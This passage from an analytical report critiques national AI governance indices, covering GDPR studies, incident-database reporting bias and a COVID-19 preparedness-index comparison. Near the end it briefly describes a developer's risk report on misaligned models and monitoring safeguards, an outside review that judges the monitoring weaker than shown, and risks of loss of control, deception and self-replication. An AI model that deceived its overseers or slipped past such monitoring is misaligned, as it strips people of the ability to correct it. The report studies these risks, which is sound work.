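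NBER adds that the American pullback moderated over time, which counts against treating the first year's figure as permanent. Its summary also says the share of EU deals with both American and EU investors rose by 37 percentage points, whereas the April 2025 paper says the probability rose by about 37 percent. If the share had been 20%, a rise of 37 percentage points would bring it to 57%, while a rise of 37 percent would bring it to about 27%.

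These figures may still change. In a later version of the same paper, Jin, Leccese and colleagues (2025) put more emphasis on how often American investors lead deals or invest alone.

### AI patents after the GDPR

Yoon and colleagues apply the same basic design to AI patents at the US patent office, with the EU as the treated group. They exclude six countries with privacy laws as strict as the GDPR, including Japan, South Korea and Switzerland, because these belong in neither the treated nor the control group.

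They date the treatment to 2011, when the EU's data protection supervisor endorsed a reform of the 1995 rules. The law was adopted in 2016 and took effect in 2018. They argue that inventors prepared for it years ahead, and their yearly estimates show a gap opening from 2011, except in 2012. But the 2021 study of venture capital found much smaller effects between 2016 and 2018 than after the rollout. If patents followed the same pattern, almost all of the average loss since 2011 would have to come from the last two years, when the loss would be about four times that average.

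The euro area's debt crisis, which was at its height in 2011, fits that date at least as well. It hit European companies much harder than companies elsewhere. Yoon and colleagues control for economic growth, but that may not capture tight credit or cuts in research budgets. They report that the effect also holds if they date the treatment to 2016 or 2018. This does not rule out the debt crisis, because a gap that opened in 2011 and lasted would show up with any of the three dates.

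Their controls include each country's accumulated AI patents, research spending and number of researchers, all from the previous year. After 2011, the law could have affected each of these, so the 10.8% could be too high or too low, depending on how the law works.

The percentages also need correcting. The model predicts the logarithm of patents, so a coefficient of −0.108 means a fall of 1 − e^(−0.108), or 10.2%, not 10.8%. The error is minor for small coefficients, but Yoon and colleagues also report that EU countries with a low score for "indulgence", a measure of how freely a culture lets people enjoy themselves, produced about 103% fewer patents, which is impossible. The coefficient of −1.029 means 64% fewer.

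The research covers 48 countries over 20 years, not 27 countries over seven years as Leroe-Munoz writes. Leroe-Munoz also calls its findings "universal", but its estimates vary widely with national culture. In EU countries that score above 50 on indulgence, the GDPR's estimated effect on patents is positive. The GDPR is a privacy law, so even a perfect estimate of its effect would not show what a law on AI safety testing or transparency does.

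### Fixed effects

Comparisons over several years can give every country its own baseline:

$$y_{it}=a_i+b_t+\beta\,\text{law}_{it}+e_{it}$$

Here y is the outcome in country i and year t. The country effect a captures whatever stays the same within a country, such as its language or long-standing wealth, and the year effect b captures whatever affects all countries in a given year. The coefficient β is then estimated by comparing countries with their own past.

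Yoon and colleagues leave country effects out of their main model because these would absorb the cultural scores, which do not change over time. That is true of the scores, but a model with country effects can still estimate how the law's effect differs between cultures. They ran such a model as a check and report consistent results.

Adding fixed effects can create a significant result as well as remove one. *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?* relates venture capital in European countries to an index of AI hiring one year later. With country and year effects, the coefficient is 3.60 with a standard error of 1.73, which is just significant (p = 0.048). The relationship is not significant without these effects, and it disappears in industry-level data. The model with fixed effects may be better, since differences between countries can hide a pattern within countries, but a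 result that depends on one specification is weak evidence.

Fixed effects do not control for causes that change over time, such as a new government that both regulates AI and cuts research budgets. They also do not remove reverse causation if a growing industry prompts a law.

### Synthetic control

Choosing the United States as the control group can decide the result. Desmet found that EU and American trends were not parallel for all her AI outcomes before the GDPR. She therefore built a synthetic control, a weighted average of several countries that matches the EU as closely as possible before the law.

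For example, suppose the EU has 10 and then 12 AI patents per million people before a law. Country A has 8 and 10, and country B has 14 and 16. Giving A a weight of two-thirds and B one-third yields 10 and 12. If A reaches 12 and B reaches 21 after the law, the synthetic EU has 15. If the real EU has 13, the estimated effect is −2 patents per million people.

Desmet used data from 2014 to 2020 and nine comparison countries. Her outcomes included highly cited AI patents, publications and venture capital for AI start-ups. Most of the estimated effects were negative but not statistically significant. They were more negative, and significant, when she accounted for countries' technological capabilities and governance.

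Her comparison group weakens the test. It includes Switzerland, Japan and South Korea, which Yoon and colleagues exclude, and Norway, which has applied the GDPR since July 2018. If these countries also slowed down, so did the synthetic EU, and the estimated effect is too small. Companies outside Europe that handle EU residents' data must also comply, so no comparison group is entirely free of the law.

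The number of comparison countries also limits what researchers can conclude from the method. In the usual test, they treat each comparison country in turn as if it had passed the law, then check whether the real gap is larger than the gaps this produces. With nine comparison countries and the EU, there are ten gaps, so the p-value cannot be lower than 1/10, and no effect, however large, could be significant at the 5% level.

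### Early evidence on the EU's AI Act

Few studies have yet examined laws written specifically for AI. *Diagnosing the impact of the EU AI Act on market access* (Graham and Nur Akcan, 2026) examined AI-enabled medical devices before and after the AI Act was announced, tracking regulatory approvals, patent filings and venture capital for AI health companies over six years. It found no sustained, statistically significant change, except in OECD data, in which the averages for EU and non-EU countries differed.

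That difference in averages does not show that the Act had an effect, since the two groups could have differed for other reasons. The absence of a significant change elsewhere does not show that the Act is harmless either. An announcement may matter less than the duties that follow it. Medical devices were also already under strict rules, so their makers may have had less to change than developers of hiring or credit software.

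Studies of AI start-ups in general will have a harder problem with timing. The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, and OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The investment boom that followed went largely to American companies. A comparison of the EU and the United States before and after 2021 would count part of that boom as an effect of the Act. Adding more years of data would not fix this. Comparing European companies that face the Act's heavier duties with similar European companies that do not would remove much of the American boom from the estimate, but it would miss any effect the Act has on both groups.

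## Testing scores against recorded harm

Most studies of the GDPR and the AI Act use patents, investment or product approvals as their outcome, but a claim that good governance makes people safer has to be tested against harm. If a score measures safety, countries with higher scores should later suffer less harm from AI than similar countries with lower scores. Predictive validity is the degree to which a measure predicts such outcomes. A university can check its entrance exam by comparing admitted students' marks with their later grades, because it records grades for all of them. No country has a comparable record of AI harms. Researchers usually substitute the incident count, which is the number of AI-related harms or hazards that a public database lists for a country, mostly from news reports.

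### How two databases count incidents

The OECD's monitor is almost fully automated. According to *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, it relies on Event Registry, a platform that processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups them by event. Language models sort the AI-related events into incidents (actual harm), hazards (harm that could plausibly follow) and unrelated events. Another model reads three articles from highly ranked outlets about each event and fills in details such as its severity and the country where it happened. The same page gives the monitor's output as around 10 incidents and hazards a day in one place and 30 in another.

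The monitor does not reliably merge reports of the same event. A model compares each new event with the ten most similar ones in the database to determine whether to merge them. Event Registry adds articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to appear as separate events. Lawsuits and court rulings often come months after the harm, so one harm can produce several entries in a country with active courts and a large press.

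This process dates from November 2024, and the OECD is now applying it to older entries. The incident data in GIAIS end in October 2024, so they come from the previous system, a text classifier for English-language news. The OECD's *Event Registry data* reports that, in tests, the classifier found 90% of the incidents in a set of sample texts, but a companion model named the type of harm correctly only 57% of the time. The 90% applies only to incidents that journalists had already written about in English, so it does not measure how many harms English-language outlets missed.

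Contributors submit reports, mostly news articles, to the AI Incident Database, and editors decide whether each one describes a new incident. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, define an incident as an alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system is implicated. Editors normally add a second article, a later lawsuit or a regulator's response to the existing record. Country data are less complete. Under the classification rules in the database's *CSETv1_Annotator-1*, annotators enter a country only if the incident happened at a specific known location, and they may enter several. A fake video that circulates online may therefore have no country.

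*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) counts 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in the OECD monitor, and 1,460 incidents in the AI Incident Database. Of the 5,866 reports submitted to the AI Incident Database, 84% came from 123 named contributors, so its coverage of a country depends heavily on what those people happen to read.

Mengesha and colleagues also searched both databases for American cases in which a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. The OECD monitor had 77 matching entries for 2025. After removing duplicates and general articles about the problem, they were left with three individual cases. The AI Incident Database had 12 matching entries, of which six were individual cases. Duplication is probably most common in countries where the press follows a story longest, and that unevenness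 would affect a ranking of countries.

### Why the more harmful place can look safer

The number of recorded incidents is the product of three quantities:

recorded incidents = amount of use × harm per use × chance that a harm is recorded

Suppose people in two countries each use AI systems 10 million times a year. In country A, one use in 10,000 causes harm, which makes 1,000 harms. Half of them reach a database, so A has 500 recorded incidents. In country B, three uses in 10,000 cause harm, which makes 3,000 harms, but only 5% reach a database, so B has 150. B looks safer because it has less than a third as many recorded incidents, even though AI use there causes harm three times as often. Dividing by use still gives 50 recorded incidents per million uses in A and 15 in B. B will look safer as long as fewer than one in six of its harms reach the database.

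A recording gap as large as 50% against 5% is plausible because small differences at each step multiply. Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters between a harm and a database entry. Somebody has to detect the harm, recognise that AI played a part, make a record, and pass it to someone who reports it. The database then has to pick up the report, and the report has to fit its definition. If 80% of cases pass each filter, 26% end up in the database, compared with 5% if 60% pass each one. They give the example of a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalises people from certain postcodes. No single applicant can afford to challenge it, no journalist writes about it, and the lender eventually replaces it.

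Good governance can also raise the number of recorded incidents. Suppose country A sets up a complaints office, which reduces harms from 1,000 to 800 and raises the share that is recorded from 50% to 75%. The database then lists 600 incidents instead of 500, even though harm has fallen by a fifth.

The chatbot case shows how much the amount of use matters. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that harmful responses of this kind in the United States rose from about 2.4 million in 2024 to 4 million in 2025, while conversations in which users sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm rose from about 4 million to 12 million. The share of these conversations with a harmful response therefore fell from 60% to 33%, even though total harm grew. The estimate is rough because it assumes that all chatbots respond as ChatGPT does. Allowing for such errors, they put the probability that harm per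 conversation fell while use grew at about 59%, and the probability that both rose at about 10%. Most of the remaining probability covers outcomes too close to classify.

### What is known about the reporting bias

Recent studies largely agree that AI incident databases favour English-speaking countries. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) notes that reports in the AI Incident Database come almost exclusively from English-language media, and that contributors submit only a very small fraction of the incidents covered in the press. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compares 1,901 incidents with companies' disclosures to investors, lists among its main limitations that such databases over-represent large, English-speaking AI companies and organisations.

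Some kinds of harm are also less likely to be recorded than others. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) analyses 1,331 incidents involving children from three databases, and its researchers warn against treating its figures as global. They expect the databases to miss slow harms in particular, such as a child's growing dependence on a chatbot, because there is no single event to report. If they are right, a country whose main problem is slow harm will look safer than one where self-driving cars crash.

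The direction of the bias over time is less clear. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which studies insurance for AI agents, describes two opposing effects. Public interest in AI brings in more reports, but as AI becomes routine, the press covers individual failures less. The paper's researchers suspect that under-reporting is the stronger effect. Both effects can also change at different rates in different countries, so comparing trends instead of totals removes the bias only if the chance that an incident gets reported stays stable in each country.

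The people who run the databases know about these problems. A roundup from the AI Incident Database (2026) notes that many AI scams exploit locally trusted people or institutions, so reports in other languages matter. Atherton and McGregor tell researchers not to present incident counts as comparative safety rates without a defensible measure of exposure (how much people use or encounter the systems). They add that a lack of records is not evidence that a country has no incidents.

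### Incident counts inside AGILE and GIAIS

AGILE uses incident counts to compare countries. Zeng and colleagues average a country's score for its number of incidents with its score for incidents relative to GDP, then subtract the result from 100, so more recorded incidents lower a country's final score. GDP is a rough stand-in for the amount of AI use, but dividing by it doesn't correct for differences between countries in how likely incidents are to be recorded.

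The governance environment pillar has only two dimensions, and the incident indicator is the only one in its dimension. With equal weights at each level, incidents make up an eighth of a country's total score, three times as much as any other indicator. A difference of 1.6 points on the incident score moves the total by 0.2 points, which was China's lead over the United States in 2025. The United States accounted for 27% of recorded incidents in 2024, so first place in the index could depend on how thoroughly the English-language press covers American companies.

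Zeng and colleagues report that middle-income countries benefit from "lower AI risk exposure". These countries' one-point lead on the governance environment pillar must come from having fewer recorded incidents, because most rich countries score higher on the pillar's other dimension, general governance readiness. If rich countries led by 20 points on readiness, for example, middle-income countries would need a 22-point lead on incidents to finish one point ahead on the pillar.

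Fewer recorded incidents improve a country's score on the index equally whether they reflect less use of AI, less harm per use or less recording. Only the first two would justify the phrase "lower risk exposure". Gillespie and colleagues found that people in emerging economies use AI more than people in advanced ones, which is evidence against the first explanation, at least for personal use, although their online samples probably overstate the gap. Less harm per use is possible, but weaker regulators and fewer specialist journalists make less recording at least as plausible.

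The direction of the scoring is odd even if the counts are accurate. Zeng and colleagues explain that more incidents make AI governance more urgent. The indicator therefore measures a country's need for governance, but AGILE averages it with measures of the governance a country already has.

The *Global Index for AI Safety* handles incidents in much the same way, and its yearly totals show that the counts are an unreliable measure of harm. The OECD monitor recorded 441 incidents for 2019 and 366 for 2022, a fall of 17% while organisations were adopting more AI. The total then jumped to 3,902 in 2023, the year after ChatGPT came out, and to 7,979 in 2024. The *Index* concludes that the global AI safety environment is becoming "increasingly severe". Harm probably did grow after 2022, because use of AI grew enormously, but more journalists were also writing about AI, which may have raised the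 counts.

The OECD interprets the same data more cautiously. Its *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts the reports into 14 themes and tracks each theme's share of media coverage. The monitor's website says that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, even as they attract more attention.

Because AGILE and GIAIS deduct points for incidents, a researcher can test their totals against incident counts only after removing the incident dimension. Even then, the correlation may have the wrong sign, because wealthier countries tend both to score higher on governance and to be more likely to have their incidents recorded. Public health researchers have encountered the same problem on a larger scale.

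### The Global Health Security Index and COVID-19

The Global Health Security Index scores countries on their capacity to prevent, detect and respond to disease outbreaks. Its first edition came out in October 2019, a few months before COVID-19 spread around the world, and ranked the United States first and the United Kingdom second. Few indices can be tested so clearly, since the scores existed before the outcome and every country faced the same virus.

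In an early study, *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score*, Haider and colleagues (2020) compared this index with scores from an evaluation that the World Health Organization coordinates. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.82, so they largely agreed on which countries were prepared. Their correlations with COVID-19 deaths per million, counted up to 1 July 2020, were 0.31 and 0.37. Haider and colleagues describe these as poor correlations, but the larger problem is that they are positive, so countries rated as better prepared tended to report more deaths.

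Other early studies reached similar conclusions. *The Global Health Security Index is not predictive of coronavirus pandemic responses* (October 2020) reached the conclusion in its title for OECD members. *Should policy makers trust composite indices?* (2021) compared the index with data from June 2020, when the United States, the United Kingdom, Sweden and Brazil were among the worst-hit countries. Vietnam and New Zealand had done much better than their rankings suggested, and Fiji and Jamaica, which the index ranked among the least prepared, had almost no cases.

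Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, repeated the comparison at several dates for the larger EU countries and the United Kingdom, and the result depended on the date. Early in the pandemic, countries with higher scores tended to have more deaths per person (a correlation of 0.52). By the end of 2020 there was no correlation. By July 2021, countries with higher scores tended to have fewer deaths per person (−0.55), and a smaller share of their known cases ended in death (−0.74).

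The change of sign does not prove that the index works. The sample has at most 28 countries, so the 95% interval around −0.55 is, at its narrowest, −0.77 to −0.22. Western European countries, which had busier airports and higher scores, probably had outbreaks earlier, while much of Eastern Europe had its worst months later. If so, the early figure would reflect travel, and the later one could partly reflect differences in wealth and vaccination.

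### Correcting for age and missing deaths

Two differences between countries could hide a benefit of preparedness. COVID-19 is far more dangerous for old people, and rich countries have older populations. Rich countries also record a larger share of their deaths. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness*, a 2024 study, cites estimates that countries detected only about 7% of infections and that the true number of deaths was at least three times the reported number.

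An invented example shows how much the two differences can matter. Suppose COVID-19 kills 5% of infected people aged 65 or over and 0.1% of infected younger people in both countries, and preparedness reduces the share of people infected from 10% to 7%.

| | Prepared, older country | Unprepared, younger country |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people infected | 7% | 10% |
| Share of people aged 65 or over | 20% | 5% |
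| Actual deaths per million | 756 | 345 |
| Share of deaths recorded | 90% | 33% |
| Recorded deaths per million | 680 | 115 |
| Deaths per million if 12.5% were 65 or over in both | 499 | 713 |

On recorded deaths, the prepared country looks almost six times worse. With the same age mix and complete records, it has 30% fewer deaths.

Excess mortality, the number of deaths from all causes above the number expected from earlier years, is one way to find missing deaths. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*, use it because it includes both direct and indirect deaths that official COVID-19 figures leave out. *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse* (2022) compares excess deaths in the first wave with official counts and looks for predictors of the excess deaths that those counts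 don't explain. Both regression and machine learning methods consistently singled out the disease detection score from among the index's categories. This is consistent with the view that many of the unexplained deaths were COVID-19 deaths that countries with weak detection had missed.

*Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* (2024) estimated how complete each country's data were and found that better-prepared countries recorded a larger share of their infections and deaths. It then compared the index with death rates 300 days into the epidemic. A 10% higher score was associated with a reported death rate 1.03 times as high, which is close to no relationship. After correction for missing deaths, the ratio was 0.93. After adjustment for age as well, which the study treats as the fairest comparison, it was 0.90, or a 10% lower death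 rate.

Most of the change came from the missing deaths rather than age. Madden (2026), in *Covid-19 related excess mortality*, also found that age mattered less than one might expect. He recalculated excess mortality for a selection of countries using a standard age distribution, and the new ranking correlated with the old one at more than 0.95, although some countries moved noticeably. The countries he selected all have detailed mortality statistics, so their age distributions are probably more alike than those of all countries.

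Madden also found a rank correlation of −0.69 between age-adjusted excess mortality and GDP per person. Rich countries tend to score higher on preparedness, so wealth could be a confounder here too.

The correction for missing deaths can itself introduce bias. Countries with poor death registers have no reliable total to compare with the official figure, so researchers estimate the total with a statistical model. If the model uses income or the quality of health care to predict missing deaths, the corrected figures will be biased in favour of rich, well-prepared countries. It is therefore worth checking which variables the model uses before accepting the result.

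The argument is still open. *The Global Health Security Index and Its Role*, a 2025 scoping review, covers 20 studies, some supporting the index and others finding no link. Five examined recovery from the disease. Three found no significant association, one found that higher scores went with more recoveries or vaccinations, and one found the opposite. The reviewers rated 17 of the 20 studies as having a low risk of bias, so weak execution does not explain the disagreement. The choice of outcomes, dates and countries probably explains more of it.

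Early critics were right that the index did not predict reported COVID-19 deaths, but this does not show that preparedness failed. Reported deaths depend partly on a country's ability to count deaths, which the index also scores. AI incident counts have the same problem and are harder to correct. Death registers record deaths from all causes, so researchers can use them to look for COVID-19 deaths that doctors missed. No register counts every unfair loan decision or every scam, and even a complete count of scams would not show which ones used AI.

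### What a fair test of an AI governance score would need

The test needs a narrower question than "is this country safer?". Mengesha and colleagues propose that every monitoring question should specify who is at risk, what exposes them, which event counts as harm, and over what period. One such question is "Among adults who applied for a loan in 2027, how many did an automated system wrongly reject?" The answer would be compared with the country's score for its rules on automated credit decisions and their enforcement, not its total across forty indicators.

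Researchers should choose the score, the harm and the end date before they see the results. They should build the score from data that predate the harm and leave out incident counts. Setting the end date in advance prevents them from choosing between Goldschmidt's 0.52 and −0.55.

The best harms to test scores against are those that somebody already counts for other reasons and for which the amount of use is known. Crashes of self-driving cars per million kilometres qualify where companies must file crash reports. Many other harms don't qualify yet. When Mengesha and colleagues applied their method to AI-enabled cyberattacks and deepfake scams, they could not tell whether harm per exposure was rising or falling, partly because attackers don't report failed attempts.

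Each country's chance of recording a harm also needs an estimate. One option is a survey that asks the same questions about AI harms everywhere, as crime surveys do to find offences that victims never reported to the police. Another is capture-recapture, a method that ecologists use to count animals. If one list has n₁ incidents, a second has n₂, and m appear on both, the estimated total is

$$N = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

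With 40 incidents on one list, 30 on the other and 12 on both, the estimated total is about 100, so the first list contains about 40% of them. The method assumes that being on one list does not make an incident more likely to be on the other. This assumption fails for the OECD monitor and the AI Incident Database, which draw on much of the same news. If the overlap were 24 instead of 12, the estimate would fall to 50. A fair application would pair a news database with an independent source, such as complaints to a regulator.

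The comparison then has to be between countries with similar incomes, and it needs enough of them. If the true correlation between a score and harm is −0.3, a study needs about 85 countries for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. Errors in measuring harm weaken the observed correlation. If half the variation in the harm figures is error, it shrinks to about −0.21 and the study needs about 170 countries. AGILE and GIAIS cover 40 countries each, and GIRAI's 135 would also be too few.

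Few jurisdictions require companies to report AI incidents, so usable harm data for 170 countries is unlikely to be available soon. Researchers could more practically track one type of harm in a few countries before and after a rule changes, using a comparison group that keeps its old rules. If the rule also changes how people report harm, the researchers need a measure that does not depend on reports, such as repeated surveys or audits in which they submit matched test applications to the same lenders.

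## National scores and risks that come from a few developers

A score can be tested against harm only if the harm has already happened, and there is no such record for the most severe risks from AI. The World Internet Conference, an international organisation that grew out of an annual internet conference in China, calls these "catastrophic and existential risks". It lists loss of control over highly autonomous systems, deception, self-replication and the spread of dangerous capabilities. These risks come mainly from frontier AI, meaning the most capable current models and the systems built on them.

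Country-level data are poorly suited to studying risks that come from particular companies and models. The harm would cross borders, so it could not be assigned to one country's score, and nobody can compare the scores with an outcome that has not occurred.

### How many countries host a frontier developer

The number of countries that host frontier AI developers ranges from one to a handful, depending on how "frontier" is defined. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds that every model at the frontier of its capabilities index since 2023 came from the United States. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with a gap of four to 14 months. The strictest definition therefore includes only the United States, while one that allows a lag of about a year also includes China.

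Looser definitions add a few more countries. Stanford HAI counts 50 "notable" models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China and 5 from South Korea. A chart by the writer Dror Poleg, with data up to August 2026, shows that the United States and China account for nearly all the computing power used to train frontier models.

National totals also depend on how a dataset counts models with authors in several countries. Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2019* (2026) counts such a model once for each country, while Poleg divides its computing power equally among them. A model with authors in the United States, Canada and France would therefore add one full model to France's total in the first dataset and a third of the model's computing power in the second. Neither figure shows that anyone in France controls the model.

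An index of 40 countries therefore has at most a few rows in which a government directly oversees a frontier developer. Restricting a correlation to those rows does not help. With two countries, r is always 1 or −1 unless they tie on one of the measures, because a straight line fits any two points. With three, r has to reach 0.997 to be significant, because the threshold t in the earlier formula is 12.7.

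### Six letter grades in GIAIS

GIAIS has a pillar for this subject, "existential safety preemption", which is weighted 60% on government planning and 40% on company strategies. The *Global Index for AI Safety* marks the government part "ABSENT" for all 40 countries, so all the differences between countries on the pillar come from the company part.

The company part consists of six grades from the 2024 AI Safety Index of the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI. The index's reviewers graded each company's strategy for existential safety. GIAIS does not explain how it converted these letters into points, so the table uses the common American scale, on which an A is worth 4, a D+ 1.3, a D 1, a D− 0.7 and an F 0. The table averages the companies in each country, gives countries without a graded company 0, and assumes that GIAIS weights its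 six pillars equally.

| Country | Companies and grades | Average grade, 0 to 100 | Pillar score | Points in the GIAIS total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | Google DeepMind D | 25 | 10 | 1.7 |
| United States | Anthropic D+, OpenAI D−, xAI F, Meta F | 12.5 | 5 | 0.8 |
| China | Zhipu AI F | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The other 37 | None | – | 0 | 0 |

China and Peru tie on this calculation, although China hosts a developer that failed the assessment and Peru hosts no graded developer. Hosting a developer can only raise a country's score, even though the risk comes from developers.

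A country's score on this pillar can change when a company moves its headquarters. Google DeepMind is based in London, but its parent company is American. If the compilers had listed it under the United States, the UK's pillar score would fall from 10 to 0 and the American score would rise from 5 to 6, without any change in how the company manages risk. The UK's total would drop from 74.6 to about 72.9, barely ahead of China's 72.7. If Meta and xAI, which both received F grades, moved abroad, the American average would double.

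The list of companies is also short, with six entries. It omits the developer of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model the compilers used to help identify papers on AI safety.

The individual grades are much more informative than national averages, which hide most of what the reviewers found. Grades within the United States range from F to D+, as wide a range as in the whole set. In February 2025, the compilers could not credit any of the 40 governments with a strategy for existential risks from AI. This finding is also useful because it does not depend on the choice of weights.

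### Danger that every country shares

Suppose the world has six frontier developers, four in country A and one each in B and C. Each has a 1% chance per year of causing a catastrophe that reaches everybody, and the chances are independent. The yearly risk is 1 − 0.99⁶, or about 5.9%, in every country, including country D, which has no developer.

If A's regulator halves the risk at its four companies, the total risk falls to 3.9% in every country. If D passes the world's strictest law for developers on its own territory, the total stays at 5.9%. D could therefore go from last to first in governance score with no change in the risk to its residents, and most of any reduction in risk for B's residents would come from A's regulator.

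The example leaves out two ways in which a country without developers can matter. Authorities in a large market can impose conditions on foreign companies that want to sell there, as the EU does with its obligations for general-purpose AI models, which began to apply in August 2025. A country with good hospitals and a practised emergency service would also probably lose fewer people to an engineered disease. A national score for emergency preparedness could reflect that, but a score for AI laws mostly would not.

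### An outcome that has not occurred

If no country has had an AI catastrophe, the outcome is 0 for every country. Its standard deviation is then also 0, and the formula for the correlation coefficient r divides zero by zero, so the correlation is undefined whatever the countries' scores are.

It is tempting to treat the clean record itself as reassuring. If an event has a probability p in each of n independent observations and never happens, the highest p that is still plausible at the 95% level satisfies

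$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

A catastrophe that reaches every country would appear in all 40 rows of a 40-country dataset at once, so three years of data give an effective sample size of three, not 120. If no catastrophe occurred in those years, the 95% upper limit on the yearly risk is 63%, which rules out almost nothing. Treating the 120 rows as independent would wrongly put that limit below 2.5%. Even the 63% figure assumes that the models of all three years were equally dangerous, and developers release more capable ones every year.

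Evidence about the risk of losing control of AI has to come from examining the models, the companies that build them and the institutions that oversee them. Researchers could instead study smaller harms, as engineers study near misses, but incident counts have a reporting bias, and nobody has shown that countries with more chatbot failures or deepfake scams are closer to a loss of control.

### An assessment without a league table

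The World Internet Conference published its first assessment of national readiness for frontier AI risks in November 2026. Yi Zeng and Enmeng Lu, who also worked on AGILE and GIAIS, helped write it, but this time the team gave no country a total score.

Researchers answered 130 yes/no questions about each of 24 countries, such as whether the country has an official channel for reporting AI incidents. The answers feed into 22 indicators in six dimensions: institutions; technical safety and evaluation; verification and compliance; monitoring and response; accountability, including for AI agents and open models; and international coordination and capacity building. On each indicator, a country receives the highest tier whose conditions it meets. The tiers, from highest to lowest, are S, A, B, C and D.

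The conditions for incident reporting show how this differs from adding up points. Tier A requires an official reporting channel, a legal duty to report, and a published record of the authorities handling a specific case since 2024. A country with a channel, a duty, coverage of near misses and rules for sharing information has a yes on four of the six questions, but it stays in Tier B if it has no such record. A Tier A country may have a yes on only three. This is deliberate, to distinguish adopting a rule from carrying it out.

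They are also stricter than the compilers of GIAIS about what counts as an AI rule, because they include general cybersecurity and data protection laws only if those laws explicitly mention AI.

The World Internet Conference warns against interpreting the results as "a judgment or ranking of any country's AI governance capacity", and does not extend its findings to countries outside the sample. Its chart lists countries alphabetically within income groups. A journalist could still count each country's S and A tiers and publish a ranking. As in GIRAI, the ranking would have weights that nobody chose, because some dimensions have four indicators and others three.

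Tiers S and A are described as "relatively stable arrangements." Institutions are the most developed dimension. About two-thirds of the 24 countries have such arrangements for setting AI standards, and more than half have them for laws and policies and for coordination between agencies. About two-thirds also monitor risk signals. Arrangements for what happens after a warning are much less common. Around 40% of the countries have stable ones for responding to incidents, and about a quarter (roughly six) have them for reporting incidents and near misses.

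For catastrophic and existential risks, the writers single out five indicators.

| Indicator | Share of the 24 countries in Tier S or A |
|---|---|
| Safety research and risk modelling | Nearly half |
| Independent verification and compliance review | More than 40% |
| Red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail) and safety audits | Fewer than 40% |
| Cross-border warnings and joint exercises | Fewer than 30% |
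| Control over deployment | About a fifth |

The 13 high-income countries are ahead overall on readiness. The eight upper-middle-income countries and the three poorer ones are at similar levels, although the poorer group is weaker on technical safety and accountability. Income does not fully explain the differences between countries.

### Weak points in the assessment

The poorest group contains only Egypt, Ethiopia and India, which are too few and too different to represent lower-income countries in general. With three or four indicators per dimension, the group's result on each dimension rests on nine or twelve tiers. Changing one tier moves the group's share by 8 to 11 percentage points, compared with about 2 or 3 points for the high-income group. Dropping India could easily reverse the finding that the poorest group is about as ready as the middle one.

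All the evidence comes from published documents. A "no" means that the researchers found nothing in the listed sources, and they acknowledge that an arrangement may exist anyway. They also considered how much public information was available when choosing countries, so governments that publish little are less likely to be in the sample, and those that are included may look less prepared than they are. For incident reporting, a regulator that investigates cases confidentially cannot lift its country into Tier A.

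Some conditions are easier to meet than the phrase "relatively stable arrangements" suggests. On the indicator for laws, a country can reach Tier A if its government has submitted an AI bill to parliament and a regulator has held one meeting about a specific AI product. The majority reported for laws and policies may therefore include countries with no binding AI law. EU regulations also count for France, Germany and Italy, so their results partly reflect the same rules.

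Where companies are based also affects the results here. A country reaches Tier A for red teaming if "domestic institutions" have published the results of adversarial tests and of tests on whole systems or agents. Companies' own documentation counts as evidence, so a country with a large developer can qualify without any government action. In a country without one, few institutions have an advanced model of their own to test. Part of the gap described as weak capacity is probably due to the uneven distribution of developers.

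These problems are smaller than those of GIAIS, mainly because the conditions for assigning tiers are published. A reader who thinks a draft bill should not count can exclude it and reassign the tiers.

### What company reviews examine

Evidence about companies concerns what a particular model can do and what would stop it. One example is the *Risk Report* that Anthropic, an American developer, published in August 2026. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, the report's 186 pages cover three threats: misaligned models, meaning models that pursue goals their developers did not intend; AI that automates AI research; and chemical and biological weapons. The argument on misalignment consists of numbered claims about named models and specific safeguards. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, and another is that monitoring and other barriers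 would probably prevent catastrophic harm from known misalignment.

Outsiders can challenge such claims one at a time, as METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, did in October 2026. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models was low as of July. They thought so mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, and gave less credit to safeguards and alignment training. They judged that Anthropic's report fell far short of ruling out misalignment with confidence. Examples missing from the public version also made them think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, summarizes the review in a heading as questioning the method while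 affirming that risk is low.

No country score could produce a finding like this, which concerns particular models in a particular month and separates two reasons for low risk. Safety that depends on limited capability ends when a more capable model arrives, while safety that depends on good monitoring might last longer. A national index would record the same lack of incidents that year in both cases.

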